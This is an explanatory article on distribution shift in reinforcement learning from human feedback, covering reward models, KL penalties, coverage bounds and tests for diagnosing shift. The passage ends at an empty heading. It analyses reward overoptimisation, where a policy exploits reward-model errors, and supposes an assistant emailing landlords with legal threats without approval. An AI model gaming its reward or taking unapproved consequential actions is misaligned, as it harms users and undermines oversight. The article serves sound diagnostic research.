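# Kinds of distribution shift facing models trained on human feedback

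## How human feedback trains a model and where a shift can enter

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model, usually a language model, on people's judgements of its responses. Developers use it when they cannot write down a rule for what makes a response good, but people can tell a better response from a worse one. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) traces the method's origins to economics, philosophy and optimal control, and describes it as an important tool for deploying recent machine-learning systems.

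Particular people gave the judgements at one time, about particular responses to particular inputs. Training then generalises those judgements to everything the model does later. Distribution shift occurs when the data a model receives in use differ from the data it learned from, and with RLHF this can happen in several ways. Users may send new kinds of input. People may change their minds about what a good response is. Training may push the model's responses away from the ones people compared, or the model may gain abilities whose use nobody has judged.

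### From example answers to a reward model

A company building a chat assistant for the general public can start from a base model, which has learned to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of web pages and may well continue a question with more questions. The company first trains this model to imitate example conversations with good answers (supervised fine-tuning). This produces a usable assistant, which serves as the reference policy, the model as it stands before reinforcement learning. A policy is a rule that gives each possible response a probability for each input. The responses that people compare usually come from the reference policy.

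The company next collects comparisons between responses. Suppose the prompt is "My landlord is keeping my deposit. What can I do?" The company draws two responses from the reference policy. Response A sets out the steps for a formal claim, and response B sympathises at length and suggests a lawyer. A labeller, meaning a person whose comparisons or ratings become training data, picks A. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues collected 64,832 such comparisons for a model that summarised Reddit posts (*Learning to summarize from human feedback*, 2020). For the InstructGPT models, labellers ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt, which yields more comparisons per prompt (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022).

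A label of this kind shows only that the labeller preferred one answer to the alternatives on the screen, and Lambert points out that all of them may be wrong. Labels are also noisy. In the summarisation project, labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers, who wrote the instructions, agreed with one another 73% of the time.

The company cannot ask a labeller about every response the assistant will produce during training, so it trains a second model, the reward model, to give each response a score that stands in for human judgement. The link between scores and choices is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It makes the probability that people prefer A to B, given input x, the logistic function of the difference between the two scores:

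P(A preferred to B | x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, A) − r(x, B)))

Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 1.8 and B a score of 0.6. The difference is 1.2, so the predicted probability that a labeller picks A is 1/(1 + e^−1.2), or about 77%. Training adjusts the reward model to assign higher probability to the choices labellers made. The loss for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the labeller's choice, which is 0.26 for A and 1.46 for B.

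The formula depends only on the difference between the two scores. Scores of 101.8 and 100.6 would give the same 77%, so a score of 1.8 has no meaning by itself until someone chooses a zero point. Stiennon and colleagues chose theirs by shifting the scores so that the human-written summaries in their data had an average score of zero.

Reducing preferences to one number is a fairly strong simplification. *Lecture 8*, on the website of Lambert's book, lists ways real preferences break the assumptions behind a single score: they depend on framing and context, they can be circular when the choices are complex (A over B, B over C, but C over A), they have several dimensions, and they drift during and after labelling.

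### Reinforcement learning and the KL penalty

The company now makes a copy of the reference policy and trains it further. The copy answers a batch of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm raises the probability of answers that scored well. No person looks at these answers. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward comes from an environment, such as a game with fixed rules. Lambert explains that here it comes from the reward model, which is itself a learned approximation.

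The standard set-up also treats one prompt and one response as a complete episode. Prompts come from a fixed collection, and Lambert notes that the response does not determine the next prompt. But in a real conversation, the tenant's second message depends on the assistant's first reply. A deployed policy can therefore change its own inputs, which it did not do in training.

Left alone, the algorithm would chase the score wherever it led, so developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. In the form that Stiennon and colleagues used, the reward for response y to input x is

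R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

where π is the policy in training, π_ref the reference policy, and β a number the developers choose. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the logarithm is the KL divergence, a measure in nats (units of natural logarithm) of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The penalty encourages the policy to keep some variety in its responses, and it keeps them near those on which the reward model learned. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes a further use. In its experiments on writing style, people judged only the style, and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. Part of what they wanted from the model was thus never in the labels at all.

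The value of β matters a great deal, and a little algebra shows how much. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out the policy that maximises the penalised reward exactly:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the reference policy opens 5% of its replies with a warm reassurance, and the reward model gives such replies an undeserved bonus of 0.5 points, all else being equal. The formula multiplies the odds of a reassuring opening by exp(0.5/β). With β at 0.5, the share of such openings rises from 5% to about 13%. With β at 0.1, it rises to 89%. The flaw in the reward model is the same in both cases, but the looser penalty makes its effect much larger. If the bonus is large enough and the penalty loose enough, the result is overoptimisation, where the score still climbs while true quality stalls or falls.

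Direct preference optimisation (DPO) solves the same formula for the reward. The score of a response is then β log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] plus a term that depends only on the input. That term cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, which uses only the difference between the scores of two responses to the same input. Developers can therefore train the policy directly on the comparisons, with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. They still need the comparisons, which remain limited in time, place and subject. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced the method, left open how such a policy generalises to unfamiliar data compared with one trained on an explicit reward, and how overoptimisation would show up in it.

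Current systems add more stages to the three-step pipeline. For Tülu 3, a fully open recipe, Lambert gives about a million instruction examples, about a million preference pairs, and then a short round of reinforcement learning on some 10,000 prompts with verifiable rewards. In that last stage, a program checks the answer, for instance to a mathematics problem. Later recipes use far more computation for this kind of training. Human judgement still enters through the three-step pipeline, but a model can now gain a good deal of skill in stages where no labeller judges anything.

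### Four parts, four kinds of shift

Four things describe the situation in which the labellers made their choices. The first is the distribution of inputs, or how often each sort of prompt turns up. The second is the distribution of responses given an input, which is the policy that produced the text. The third is the judgement people would give of any response to any input, whether or not anyone asks them. The fourth is the set of actions the assistant can take, given its skill, tools and access to other systems.

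Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, build a theory on the first three. In the labelled data, prompts come from one distribution and answers come from the reference policy. In use, prompts come from another distribution and answers come from the trained policy. The reward model's error is the gap between its score and a target reward, which represents true human judgement. They derive a bound on how much damage a shift can do, but they hold the target reward fixed, so the theory does not cover changes in human judgement.

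Each kind of shift is a change in one part while the other three stay put.

**Input shift** is a change in the inputs. The company paid freelancers to invent its prompts in English. After launch, tenants paste in forty-page rental contracts, some in Polish. No labeller ever saw such a contract, though people would judge any given answer about one just as they would have before.

In **judgement shift**, the input and response stay the same, but the verdict changes. For example, Response A may have given the legal deadline for returning a deposit. If parliament then changes the deadline, the response becomes wrong, even though labellers were right to prefer it earlier. Users' tastes can also change. They may grow tired of the three lines of caution they once liked under every answer, and the assistant itself may have influenced their tastes.

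The reassuring openings are an example of **optimisation-induced shift**, in which training moves the policy's responses away from those used to train the reward model. The company's users still ask the same questions and want the same answers, but 89% of replies now open with reassurance, compared with only 5% when the labellers did their work. The reward model's training data contains few pairs in which both replies open this way, so there is little data to support its scores for the kind of reply the policy now usually produces.

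Finally, suppose the company connects the assistant to users' email, so that it can write to the landlord by itself and threaten legal action in the tenant's name. The labellers compared advice about letters, but they never compared sending a letter immediately with drafting it and waiting for approval. This is **capability-induced shift**, which occurs when a model gains skills, tools or access that let it take actions that are rare or absent in the feedback data.

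The fourth kind is the hardest to pin down because it can seem impossible in theory. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) notes that language models of the usual design give every possible response a probability above zero, so in that sense every text is already available to the model. But a labeller will never see a response with a probability of one in a trillion. The same words can also amount to a different act. For example, "send the letter" was a harmless sentence before the assistant had an email account. The definition of an action therefore has to include the response's effects.

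Tang and colleagues' bound relies on a related condition, that any response the trained policy could produce had some chance of appearing in the labelled data. Otherwise, their measure of coverage (how well the labelled data represent what the policy now receives and produces) has no finite value. If a "response" includes its effects, a new tool can break this condition by allowing effects that had no chance of appearing in the labelled data, and collecting more labels of the same kind would not fix that.

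Real events rarely change only one part. The email connection will also attract users with new kinds of requests, which adds input shift to the capability gain. The four definitions are still useful in such cases because the company can use them to check for each kind of change separately.

### Where the terms come from

Covariate shift is a change in the inputs (which statisticians call covariates) while the relation between input and outcome stays the same. The term became standard through Shimodaira's paper *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2001, usually cited as 2000). With plentiful data, such a shift misleads an ordinary fit only if the model is misspecified, meaning too simple to express the true relation. For example, the best straight-line fit to a curve depends on which part of the curve the data come from, while a model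 that can match the curve's shape gives the same fit either way. With few data, even a flexible model can be badly wrong in regions where it has no data.

"Concept shift" belongs with the machine-learning literature on concept drift, which covers data streams where the right answer for a given input changes over time. Some writers use "drift" for any change in the data, including input shift, so it helps to check which sense a paper uses.

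There is also disagreement about how to classify optimisation-induced shift. The reward model takes a prompt and a response together as input, so a change in the policy's responses is a change in the reward model's inputs, with human judgement fixed. Ackermann and colleagues therefore treat overoptimisation as covariate shift under misspecification. They argue that, given unlimited comparisons of the reference policy's responses, the reward model settles on the best approximation of human judgement for those responses. After some updates, the policy produces different responses, for which a different approximation would be best. The two approximations generally coincide only at the first update, so even unlimited comparisons of the reference policy's responses cannot guarantee the best policy.

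This reading is sound and lets researchers use many existing statistical tools, but it leaves out the cause of the shift. Reinforcement learning moves the policy towards outputs that the reward model scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake, whereas new users don't choose their questions to find its mistakes. That difference matters enough to someone repairing a system to justify a separate name.

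### Two learned objects, two ways to fail

The pipeline produces a reward model and a policy, and a distribution shift can cause either to fail. The reward model scores the policy's outputs during training. After training, the company can stop running the reward model, and users interact only with the policy. A wrong score can harm users only through behavior the policy has already learned or will learn in the next round of training.

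In the Polish rental contract example, users might complain that the assistant misreads clauses. The reward model may rank correct readings above incorrect ones, while the policy still produces incorrect ones because it was never trained on contracts. That is a policy failure, and further training on contracts with the existing reward model could well fix it. Alternatively, the reward model may score a fluent misreading above a clumsy correct one. The same training would then make the problem worse, so the company needs to collect new human judgements first. Because the complaints look the same in both cases, the company can tell the cases apart by asking competent people to rank several of the assistant's answers and checking whether the reward model ranks them the same way.

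Either the reward model or the policy can generalise to new data without the other. Stiennon and colleagues tested the two separately when they moved from Reddit posts to news articles. They report that the reward model generalised to new datasets, and that the policy, with no training on news, wrote summaries nearly as good as those of similar length from a model fine-tuned on news.

With DPO, the reward model and the policy are harder to separate because a single network both scores and writes answers. One can still compute the scores implied by its probabilities and compare the resulting ranking with people's, to check whether the network correctly ranks answers that it fails to write. Judgement shift makes the reward model and the policy out of date together. Comparing the reward model with the old labels will not reveal this, because it may still agree with them perfectly.

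## Working out which kind of shift has occurred

Suppose the tenants' assistant has been running for six months, and users rate its answers lower than they did at launch. Any of the four kinds of shift, or several together, could have caused the fall. Collecting more comparisons on short English questions won't help if the problem is with Polish contracts, and retraining on the old labels won't help if people have changed their minds. To find the cause, the company has to vary one part of the situation at a time and check when the reward model's ratings stop matching people's. Tang and colleagues prove a bound that shows how to separate the effect of new inputs from the effect of new responses, as well as the limits of this kind of reasoning.

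### The bound, step by step

Tang and colleagues put all rewards on a scale from 0 to 1. Here r̂(x, y) is the reward model's score for response y to input x, r*(x, y) is the score that true human judgement would give, and e(x, y) = r̂(x, y) − r*(x, y) is the error. The aim is to limit how far the reward model's average score for the policy's responses in use can be from the true average.

The KL penalty is the same whichever reward one uses, so it cancels when one subtracts the true objective from the learned one. Only the average error remains:

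gap = E_use[e(x, y)]

Here E_use is the average over the prompts users send and the responses the trained policy gives. The company has labels for a different mixture of prompts and responses, so the next step rewrites the gap as an average over the labelled data. Each prompt-response pair gets a weight w(x, y), which is its probability in use divided by its probability in the labelled data:

E_use[e] = E_label[w · e]

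A pair that makes up 1% of the labelled data and 5% of use has a weight of 5. (Importance weighting, one of the remedies for optimisation-induced shift, relies on the same identity.)

The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then separates the weights from the errors. It states that the average of a product is never larger than the product of the two root mean squares:

|E_label[w · e]| ≤ √E_label[w²] · √E_label[e²]

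The last factor is the reward model's root mean squared error on the labelled data. The factor before it is the coverage coefficient, C = √(1 + χ²), where χ² is the chi-squared divergence, another measure of how far one distribution has moved from another. C is 1 when use matches the labelled data exactly, and it increases as they become more different.

Finally, every pair arises in two stages, first a prompt and then a response to it. The weight is therefore a product of two ratios:

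w(x, y) = [ρ(x) / ρ_label(x)] · [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

where ρ is the distribution of prompts in use and ρ_label their distribution in the labelled data. The root mean square of the first ratio, over labelled prompts, is the prompt factor. The policy factor is the root mean square of the second ratio, over the reference policy's responses, for whichever labelled prompt makes it largest. Taking the worst prompt makes the product of the two at least as large as C, which gives

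|gap| ≤ C_prompt · C_policy · √(mean squared error)

Tang and colleagues recommend this factorisation for diagnosis because changes in prompts and changes in the policy have different causes in practice and need different fixes. Their full theorem has two other terms, for testing on a finite sample and for the common practice of clipping extreme values in the KL penalty, but these do not help distinguish the kinds of shift.

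Other methods also have bounds of this form. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) studies a procedure that draws N responses from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest score, without reinforcement learning. The procedure's guarantee also depends on a coverage coefficient and the reward model's error.

### A worked example

Suppose 90% of the company's labelled prompts were short questions and 10% were pasted contracts, while users now send equal numbers of each. The prompt factor is

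C_prompt = √(0.5²/0.9 + 0.5²/0.1) = √2.78 ≈ 1.67

Contracts account for 2.5 of the 2.78, because they are the prompts that have become more common.

Suppose also that 5% of the reference policy's replies opened with reassurance and 40% of the trained policy's replies do, whatever the prompt. (With the undeserved bonus of 0.5 points used earlier, a β of about 0.2 would produce this change.) The policy factor is

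C_policy = √(0.6²/0.95 + 0.4²/0.05) = √3.58 ≈ 1.89

The product is 3.15, so a reward model with a root mean squared error of 0.05 on the labelled data it learned from could overrate the deployed assistant by as much as 3.15 × 0.05, or about 0.16.

This is a ceiling, and the real gap may be well below it. If the reward model overrated every response by 0.05, the gap in use would still be 0.05. The gap gets near the ceiling only if the errors are concentrated in the replies whose share has grown most. Here, those are replies about contracts that open with reassurance, which have gone from 0.5% of the labelled data to 20% of use, a fortyfold increase. If a reward model overrated these replies by 0.71 and made no other errors, its root mean squared error on the labelled data would still be 0.05, but its gap in use would be 0.2 × 0.71, or 0.14. Reinforcement learning makes this pattern of errors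 more likely because it favours replies that the reward model overrates.

It would be misleading to treat 0.16 as a number the company could compute for its own system.

 

The mean squared error compares the reward model with true human judgement on an absolute scale, and Tang and colleagues note that pairwise labels do not normally reveal it. The two categories of reply are also a simplification. "Opens with reassurance" covers a vast number of texts, and the arithmetic holds only if the reward model's average error within each category stays the same when the policy changes which texts it writes. Working with individual texts avoids that assumption, but then the policy factor is at least exp(KL/2), where KL is the policy's divergence from the reference. At 10 nats the factor is at least 148, and the bound allows a gap of any size. The bound is therefore more useful for deciding what to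 measure than for estimating harm.

### Adding a change in judgement

Tang and colleagues hold the true reward fixed. The following term for judgement shift is an extension of their result and does not appear in their paper. Write r*_then for people's judgement when the company collected its labels and r*_now for their judgement today. By the triangle inequality (the direct route between two points is never longer than a detour),

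|E_use[r̂ − r*_now]| ≤ |E_use[r̂ − r*_then]| + |E_use[r*_then − r*_now]|

The original bound covers the first term on the right. Call the second J, the average change in judgement over today's prompts and responses. The extended bound is

|gap| ≤ C_prompt · C_policy · √(mean squared error) + J

Suppose people have grown tired of reassurance and now value replies that open with it 0.2 less than before. These replies make up 40% of use, so J is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, and the ceiling rises from 0.16 to 0.24. Fitting the old labels better would lower the first term but would not change J.

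J also depends on the policy's current behaviour. When only 5% of replies opened with reassurance, the same change of taste would have caused a drop of 0.01. A judgement shift can therefore harm a company mainly because an optimisation-induced shift came first.

### Why the bound fails for new actions

Suppose the assistant now answers 40% of requests by sending the landlord an email, and that the reference policy would have written the necessary command once in a million replies. The policy factor becomes

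C_policy = √(0.4²/0.000001 + 0.6²/0.999999) ≈ 400

With the same training error of 0.05, the bound allows a gap of 20 on a scale where no gap can exceed 1. The bound still holds, but it gives the company no information. To lower the bound to 0.1, the reward model's root mean squared error would have to be 0.00025.

The KL divergence for this change is only about 4.9 nats because KL averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, so a ratio of 400,000 contributes about 13 before averaging. The chi-squared divergence uses the ratio itself. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the value of chi-squared reflects how far a reward model's accuracy on the reference policy's responses carries over to another policy, while the value of KL does not. Their coverage coefficient for a single prompt is the square of the policy factor, so here it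 would be 160,000. In the guarantee for their proposed training method, the number of comparisons needed to match a given policy grows in proportion to that coefficient.

Coverage can be poor even though a language model gives every string of text some probability. The training loss for a word is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, which grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Training therefore favours models that spread a little probability over all words, including words that make no sense in context. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (Hewitt, Manning and Liang, 2022) describes a language model as a mixture of the true distribution of text and a nearly uniform "smoothing" distribution. The paper calls this an idealised assumption, but it explains why a tiny positive probability need not mean that the model has learned anything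 about the text.

A labeller would also be unlikely to see the email command. A data set the size of Stiennon and colleagues' contains 129,664 responses, two for each comparison. If they all came from the reference policy, the expected number containing the command would be 0.13, and there would be an 88% chance that none did.

The method of drawing responses can reduce coverage further. Many systems use truncated sampling, which sets the probability of unlikely words to zero. Top-p sampling, for example, keeps only the smallest set of likely words whose probabilities add up to at least p. Hewitt and colleagues report that the language model GPT-2 gives "is" a probability of 0.96 after the words "My name", so top-p sampling with p at 0.95 excludes "was" and every other continuation. If the company drew its comparison responses this way, many texts had no chance of reaching a labeller, and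 the coverage coefficient is infinite for a policy that now produces them.

### Four tests

The tests below, which are not a published protocol, combine the factorisation above with an approach from other areas of machine learning. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* uses that approach for ordinary predictive models.

The method in that 2023 paper splits a fall in performance into parts by holding the distribution of inputs fixed while the relation between input and outcome changes, and then doing the reverse. With human feedback, one can vary the prompts, the responses and the date of the judgement. Each of the first three tests changes one of these, and the fourth checks for actions that comparing existing texts would not reveal.

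| Test | Prompts | Responses | A bad result points to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relabel old pairs | Old | Old | Judgement shift |
| Label new prompts | New | Drawn afresh from the reference policy | Input shift |
| Label current responses | Old | Drawn from the current policy | Optimisation-induced shift |
| Search the logs | As users sent them | As the assistant acted | Capability-induced shift |

Today's labellers do all the labelling. The main measure is the reward model's accuracy, the share of pairs in which it gives the higher score to the response the labeller picked. The company must use old pairs that it kept out of the reward model's training, because the model may have memorised accidental labels in its training pairs. Its agreement with fresh labels on those pairs would then fall even if nobody had changed their mind.

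### Relabelling old pairs

Labellers see the same prompts and responses as before, so new inputs or responses can't explain a change in their choices. If the reward model matched 72% of the original labels but matches 66% of the new ones, the labellers' judgement has probably changed. If its accuracy stays about the same, the company can rule out a large change of judgement on this material and look for another cause.

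Many labels will change for no lasting reason, so the company needs to know how often labellers contradict themselves when nothing has changed (their retest reliability). Noise alone should turn about as many of the reward model's matches into mismatches as the reverse. McNemar's test checks this by counting only the pairs whose status changed. Suppose that, of 1,000 relabelled pairs, the reward model matches only the old label on 110 and only the new label on 60. Its accuracy has fallen by five points, and an imbalance that large would arise by chance about twice in 10,000 trials. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a Python library for comparing language models, provides an exact form of the test for fewer than 25 changed pairs and an approximate form for 25 or more.

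The test can miss changes that cancel out. If half the labellers have come to like legal detail more and the other half less, accuracy may stay the same even though many individual labels flip. Comparing the total number of flips with the number expected from retesting would catch this.

A real difference between the two rounds may also come from hiring different labellers or rewriting their instructions, rather than from the passage of time. Bringing back some of the original labellers, with the original instructions, helps to separate these causes.

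Even a clean result covers only what the old pairs contain. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* points out that outcomes can be compared between two periods only for inputs that appear in both. If nobody judged answers about Polish contracts at the start, the company cannot tell whether views on them have changed. Changes in views on rare responses are also easy to miss. When 5% of replies opened with reassurance, fewer than one pair in ten compared such a reply with a plain one, so a strong turn against reassurance would barely change the overall figure. The company should examine those pairs separately, and relabel extra ones if it has them.

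This test comes first because it establishes whether the old labels can still serve as a baseline for the other tests, and because changed outcomes are a common cause of falling performance. *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) cites earlier work that found them to be the main cause across a wide range of cases. That evidence comes from machine learning in general and may not carry over to human feedback.

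### Labelling new prompts with old-policy responses

The company takes a sample of recent prompts, draws two responses to each from the saved reference policy, with the sampling settings it used originally, and has labellers compare them. The comparison figure is the reward model's accuracy on the relabelled old pairs. Labels from the same period then sit on both sides, so a general change in judgement does not masquerade as input shift. If accuracy is clearly lower on the new prompts, the reward model has failed to generalise to them. (Measurements of how much accuracy falls on shifted prompts and responses belong with the discussion of new inputs.)

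If the reward model's accuracy holds up but users still complain about contracts, the problem may be in the policy instead. The policy may never have been trained on contracts, even though the reward model can rank answers about them. This test cannot show that directly, but the result would make further training with the existing reward model worth trying.

New prompts may be harder to judge. If two competent people agree on 80% of pairs about short questions and on 65% of pairs about contracts, even an excellent reward model will score lower on contracts. Having a second person label part of each sample helps estimate how much of the drop comes from disagreement between people. The reference policy may also handle contracts so badly that both answers are useless and labellers choose almost at random.

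Prompts from later in a conversation include the current policy's earlier replies, so a user's third message comes with two of them. A test that samples these prompts is therefore affected by the current policy's behavior, which the test was meant to exclude. Using only opening messages avoids this problem but misses input shift that appears later in conversations.

### Labelling old prompts with current responses

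This test keeps the original prompts but uses responses from the current policy. If the reward model is less accurate on these responses than on relabelled old pairs, training has probably moved the policy toward responses that the reward model scores unreliably.

This test can miss the reward model's error if both replies in each pair come from the current policy. Suppose 89% of replies open with reassurance, as in the earlier example with a loose penalty. In about four pairs out of five, both replies then get the same undeserved bonus, which cancels when the reward model compares them, so the ranking may still be good. The company should therefore also pair current replies with replies from the reference policy to the same prompts. Accuracy on these mixed pairs is hard to compare with accuracy on old pairs, because the two replies may differ more. Comparing predicted and actual win rates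 is more informative. If applying the Bradley-Terry formula to the reward model's scores predicts that people will prefer the current reply in 80% of mixed pairs, but they prefer it in only 60%, the reward model overrates the current policy.

Accuracy on pairs of current responses can also fall even if the reward model has not become worse. Reinforcement learning tends to make responses more alike, and people rank similar responses less consistently. Comparing the model's predicted probabilities with people's actual choices helps here too, because a good reward model will predict close to 50% for such pairs.

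High accuracy means that the reward model agrees with labellers, who make mistakes. If the policy has learned to write fluent misreadings that fool both the reward model and the labellers, accuracy will stay high. Some of the labelling should therefore go to people with the time and knowledge to check the answers.

### Searching the logs for new actions

The last test can begin without comparisons. The company lists the kinds of action that appear in its labelled data, such as giving advice, asking a question or drafting a letter. It then uses the assistant's logs to list what the assistant has done, including calls to other systems and their effects. An action type that is frequent in the logs but missing from the labelled data is evidence of capability-induced shift.

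The number of labelled responses limits how common a missing action could have been. If none of n responses contains an action, then with 95% confidence its true share is below roughly 3/n. For 129,664 responses, that is about 0.002%. If the action now makes up 40% of replies, the policy factor is at least about 83, and with a training error of 0.05 the bound allows a gap larger than the whole reward scale. The company can conclude that the old data provide no reliable information about this action, without first showing that the reward model scores it wrongly.

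Whether an action counts as new depends on how finely the company sorts actions. "Produces text" would cover everything the assistant has ever done, while "emails a landlord on a Tuesday" would make almost every action new. A sensible rule is to separate two actions when a labeller would need to know the difference to judge them. This rule separates sending a letter from saving a draft, and actions the user can undo from those the user can't. Logs that record only the assistant's words won't show these differences.

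A new action in the logs may have a cause other than new tools. Users may have only recently begun to ask for it, or reinforcement learning may have made a rare behavior common. To check, the company can give the saved reference policy the same tools in a sandbox and send it the same prompts. If the reference policy takes the action about as often as the current policy, the tools or the prompts explain the change, and testing with old prompts can help tell which. If it rarely takes the action, later training is responsible, either because it made the model more skilled or because the reward favored the action. The logs also do not show actions that the assistant could take but has not yet taken.

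### When several tests give bad results

*Exploring Covariate and Concept Shift for Detection and Calibration of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2021) observes that input shift and concept shift almost always occur together in images. For example, adding noise to a picture changes the input and also makes its correct class less certain. Similarly, a badly scanned contract could make the correct judgement of an answer about it less certain. So the company still needs to run the other tests after a bad result on one.

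The reward model may still be at fault even if it does well on all of the first three tests. In the worked example, the greatest growth was in contracts answered with a reassuring opening. The second test contains few reassuring openings, because the reference policy rarely wrote them, and the third contains few contracts, so a reward model could pass both and still fail on the combination. The company should therefore also label a sample of new prompts with current responses, which is what users see. If accuracy on this sample is much lower than the separate tests suggest, the failure lies in the combination, and new labels have to come from there.

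The size of each part can depend on the order of the changes. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) changes the inputs first and the outcomes second, so its outcome term is an average over the new inputs. Relabelling old pairs gives an average over the old inputs. If people have changed their minds mainly about contracts, the two figures will differ even with perfect measurement, though both are correct.

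### How many comparisons a test needs

Suppose the reward model's accuracy on old pairs is 72%, and the company wants to notice a fall to 66%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall of that size (80% power). Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a general formula for this kind of calculation. For two separate samples of yes-or-no results it becomes

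n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.72 × 0.28 + 0.66 × 0.34] / 0.06² ≈ 930

The company therefore needs about 930 comparisons of old pairs and about 930 of new pairs. Smaller effects require many more. For example, detecting a fall from 72% to 69% would take about 3,600 of each.

Some arrangements need fewer comparisons. Relabelling uses the same pairs twice, so part of the noise cancels. If the reward model's matches with the labels in the two rounds have a correlation of 0.5, about 465 pairs are enough. If relabelling shows no change in judgement, the company can use its old labels as the baseline for the other tests. With 10,000 old held-out comparisons, it would need about 510 new ones to detect the six-point fall.

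The calculation assumes that comparisons are independent, but in feedback data they often aren't. A labeller who ranks nine responses to one prompt produces 36 comparisons, but these share a prompt and a judge, so they carry less information than 36 comparisons from separate prompts. On three standard tests of language models, Miller found that standard errors that allowed for such grouping were 1.1, 1.9 and 3.05 times the naive ones. The required sample grows with the square of that ratio, so in the worst of these cases a requirement of 930 comparisons would rise to more than 8,600. Taking one pair per prompt and spreading the work over many labellers avoids most of the problem.

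Running three tests also makes a false alarm more likely. If the tests were independent and each had a 5% false-alarm rate, at least one would raise an alarm about 14% of the time when nothing was wrong. Holm's correction, which Chandrahas's library includes, accounts for this by applying stricter thresholds to smaller p-values. With three tests, the smallest p-value must fall below 0.05/3, the next below 0.05/2, and the last below 0.05.

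An average can also hide where accuracy has fallen. Accuracy of 66% could mean a mild decline everywhere, or it could mean that accuracy is still 72% on nine tenths of prompts but 12% on the rest, where the reward model would be consistently preferring the worse answer. A sample of 930 would contain only about 93 prompts from the smaller group, enough to detect a failure that extreme but not a six-point fall within the group. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* looks for subgroups with large declines, and has an expert set the smallest group and the smallest decline worth finding before the analysis begins. For the tenants' assistant, the company might decide to look for falls of at least ten points in any type of prompt that makes up at least a tenth of use, and then collect enough labels from each type to detect them.

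## Measuring and repairing failures on new inputs

If the tests point to input shift, the company needs to know how serious such failures usually are and which repair to try first. Most of the evidence on reward models comes from experiments in which researchers deliberately changed the text. Much of the evidence on policies comes from video games and small language models, so it is a less certain guide to how a chat assistant will behave.

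### An experiment with translated text

LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, tested a small reward model from the OpenAssistant project on Stiennon and colleagues' comparisons of summaries. They then machine-translated the prompts, the summaries or both into French, German and Spanish. The table gives averages over the three languages.

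| Prompts | Responses | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating the prompts lowered accuracy by two points, and translating the summaries lowered it by more than six. Accuracy varied little between languages, and the lowest was 63.5%, for text entirely in German. The bottom row is the closest match to the tenants' Polish contracts, since people who write in Polish usually want an answer in Polish.

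LeVine and colleagues kept the original labels, assuming that the better English summary would still be better in French. Machine translation can make two summaries harder to tell apart, so part of the drop may come from the translations.

The last column measures calibration, which is how well the reward model's confidence matches its accuracy. Its confidence in a choice is the Bradley-Terry probability it gives to the response it scores higher. Choices made with 80% confidence should be right 80% of the time. LeVine and colleagues sorted the choices into ten bands by confidence and took the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band. They then averaged the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more choices.

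LeVine and colleagues also garbled the text by inserting, deleting or replacing random words at increasing rates. When the responses were slightly garbled, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the reward model became overconfident. When they were badly garbled, confidence fell sharply as well, and calibration was better than on clean text. Results on translated text were similar to those on text in which each word had about a 15% chance of being disturbed, which is within the overconfident range. The company therefore can't rely on low confidence as a warning when responses are mildly unfamiliar. LeVine and colleagues do not claim that random words resemble any real shift, so the exact pattern may not carry over.

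Garbling the prompts had surprisingly little effect on the reward model, even when they consisted entirely of random words. This may be because the model scored summaries largely by qualities such as fluency and made little use of the posts they were meant to summarise, rather than because it was robust. Such a model would do badly when a new prompt calls for a different kind of answer.

### The energy score as a detector

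LeVine and colleagues also tried to detect unfamiliar pairs automatically, with a measure borrowed from research on classifiers. The energy score of a pair of responses A and B is

S = −log(e^r(x, A) + e^r(x, B))

A high value of S is supposed to mean that the pair is unlike the training data. S is −2.06 for reward scores of 1.8 and 0.6, and 0.53 for scores of −1.0 and −1.5, so the second pair would count as less like the training data.

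The usual measure of a detector is its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen shifted pair gets a higher value than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing gives 50%. The energy score reached 63% for translated prompts, 73% for translated responses and 77% when both were translated. A second measure is the share of shifted pairs accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of ordinary pairs, the conventional level. This share was about 71% when only the prompt or only the responses were translated, and 60% when both were.

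These figures are weak, especially since a change of language is one of the easiest shifts to recognise. This is partly because a reward model learns to give poor responses low scores, so two bad but familiar answers also get a high energy score. The level of the reward scores is also arbitrary, and adding three points to both scores lowers S by three. But a classifier's outputs can be shifted in the same way, and LeVine and colleagues cite benchmarks in which the energy score beats simpler detectors on classifiers, so the arbitrary level cannot fully explain the weak results.

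### Prompts that ask for a different kind of answer

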